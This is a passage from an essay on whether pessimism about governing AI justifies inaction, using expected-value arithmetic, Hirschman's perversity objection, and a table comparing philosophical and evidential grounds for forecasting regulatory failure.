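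Marušić's argument covers only what a person or group controls. A company can resolve to wait, but it can't resolve that its rivals will. A senator can resolve to vote for a bill but controls only one vote in 100. "We will govern AI" expresses a resolution only if "we" refers to a group that can act as one, and the world as a whole is not yet such a group. Until it is, the statement is closer to a prediction, and people should judge it by the evidence.

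### Why poor odds don't justify doing nothing

Even a well-founded pessimist may have good reason to act. Suppose that without a rule there is a 60% chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units, and that trying to introduce the rule would lower this to 59%. The attempt costs 5 units of money and effort. Its expected benefit is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

which is twice its cost. The disaster remains more likely than not, and in 99 cases out of 100 the attempt changes nothing, but it is still worth making. A pessimist would have to think that it lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point before the cost outweighed the benefit.

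Now suppose the rule also has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 600 units, for instance by driving research into a country with weaker safeguards. The expected harm is 6, so the total cost is

5 + 0.01 × 600 = 11

and the attempt is no longer worth making. The rule is just as likely to work as before. What has changed is the fear of making things worse, which is Hirschman's perversity objection, and anyone who rejects the rule for this reason has stopped arguing that it is futile.

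A small change in the numbers can also reverse the answer. If the chance of harm were 0.8% instead of 1%, the downsides would total 9.8 and the attempt would be worthwhile again. Nobody can measure the side effects of an untried rule to within 0.2 percentage points. When the estimates are this close, it makes more sense to look for a version of the rule that has less potential for harm or is easy to repeal than to argue over which estimate is larger.

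A pessimist could also object that the money and effort would do more good elsewhere. If spending 5 units on technical safety research would lower the chance of disaster by three percentage points, for an expected benefit of 30, the research should come first. This may be a good reason for a particular person to leave AI policy alone and address the danger in another way.

### Comparing the grounds

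The table puts the same four questions to each ground.

| Ground | What would change its holder's mind | Does the speed of AI matter? | Which rules does it cover? | Can the prediction affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of past technologies | More cases, including forgotten failures | Somewhat, since faster technologies may be harder to control | Rules similar to past ones | A little |
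| Forecasting models | Wrong forecasts or better inputs | Yes, a great deal | One rule at a time | Yes, if governments or companies react |
| Heilbroner's fixed order | Societies that developed technologies in a different order | No | None directly | Hardly |
| Winner's drift | Institutions that regularly spot side effects in time | Yes, because faster change leaves less time | All rules that rely on foresight | Yes, if a warning leads to better institutions |
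| Completion conjecture | A possible capability that nobody ever develops, which nobody could confirm | No | Permanent bans | Hardly |
| Idle argument | Seeing the mistake in its logic | No | All | Yes, by discouraging effort |
| James on belief | Evidence that success doesn't depend on confidence | Only if it leaves no time to build trust | Rules that need cooperation | Yes, this is his main point |
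| Kant on hope | Proof that the aim is impossible | No, unless time runs out | None in particular | Yes, by keeping people at work |
| Marušić on resolve | Learning that the action isn't up to them | Only if it makes the action harder | A person's or group's own commitments | Yes, if predicting failure weakens resolve |

The futility argument depends on the speed of AI, but strict determinism and the completion conjecture don't. A determinist would have been just as doubtful about governing the steam engine. If someone says AI moves too fast to govern but would be just as pessimistic if progress slowed by half, speed isn't their real reason, and examples of quick regulators or forecasts of slower progress won't persuade them.

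Evidential and philosophical grounds also differ in how many rules they cover. Evidence about a waiting period is of little use in judging liability law, so no single study can show that every rule will fail. A determinist theory of history seems to cover every rule at once, but only because it gives no dates. Adding a forecast supplies a date, but an uncertain one, so the two together can't show that superintelligence is certain to arrive before any rule can help.

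Optimists can make the same mistake. Even together, humanity's survival of every technology so far and Kant's argument that people may hope don't make success likely. The survival record is also weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to study it if humanity had gone extinct. An optimist who expects countermeasures to appear in time should be able to say which ones and by when.

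Views of history are easier to test when they include dates or numbers. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, predicted that internet use would settle at about 72%. It has since reached about 92% in the United States. Adams expected too much acceleration and Modis too little. Even so, a missed date rarely defeats the theory behind it, since supporters can usually say the curve will bend later.

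Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. A forecaster who gives a treaty a 10% chance of success may discourage governments from joining it, but one who says 50% to encourage them is no longer giving an honest forecast. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by publishing separate estimates for different decisions, for example a 60% chance of success if the United States and China both join and a 2% chance if either stays out. Each of the two governments can then see how much depends on its own decision, which a single figure of 10% would not show.
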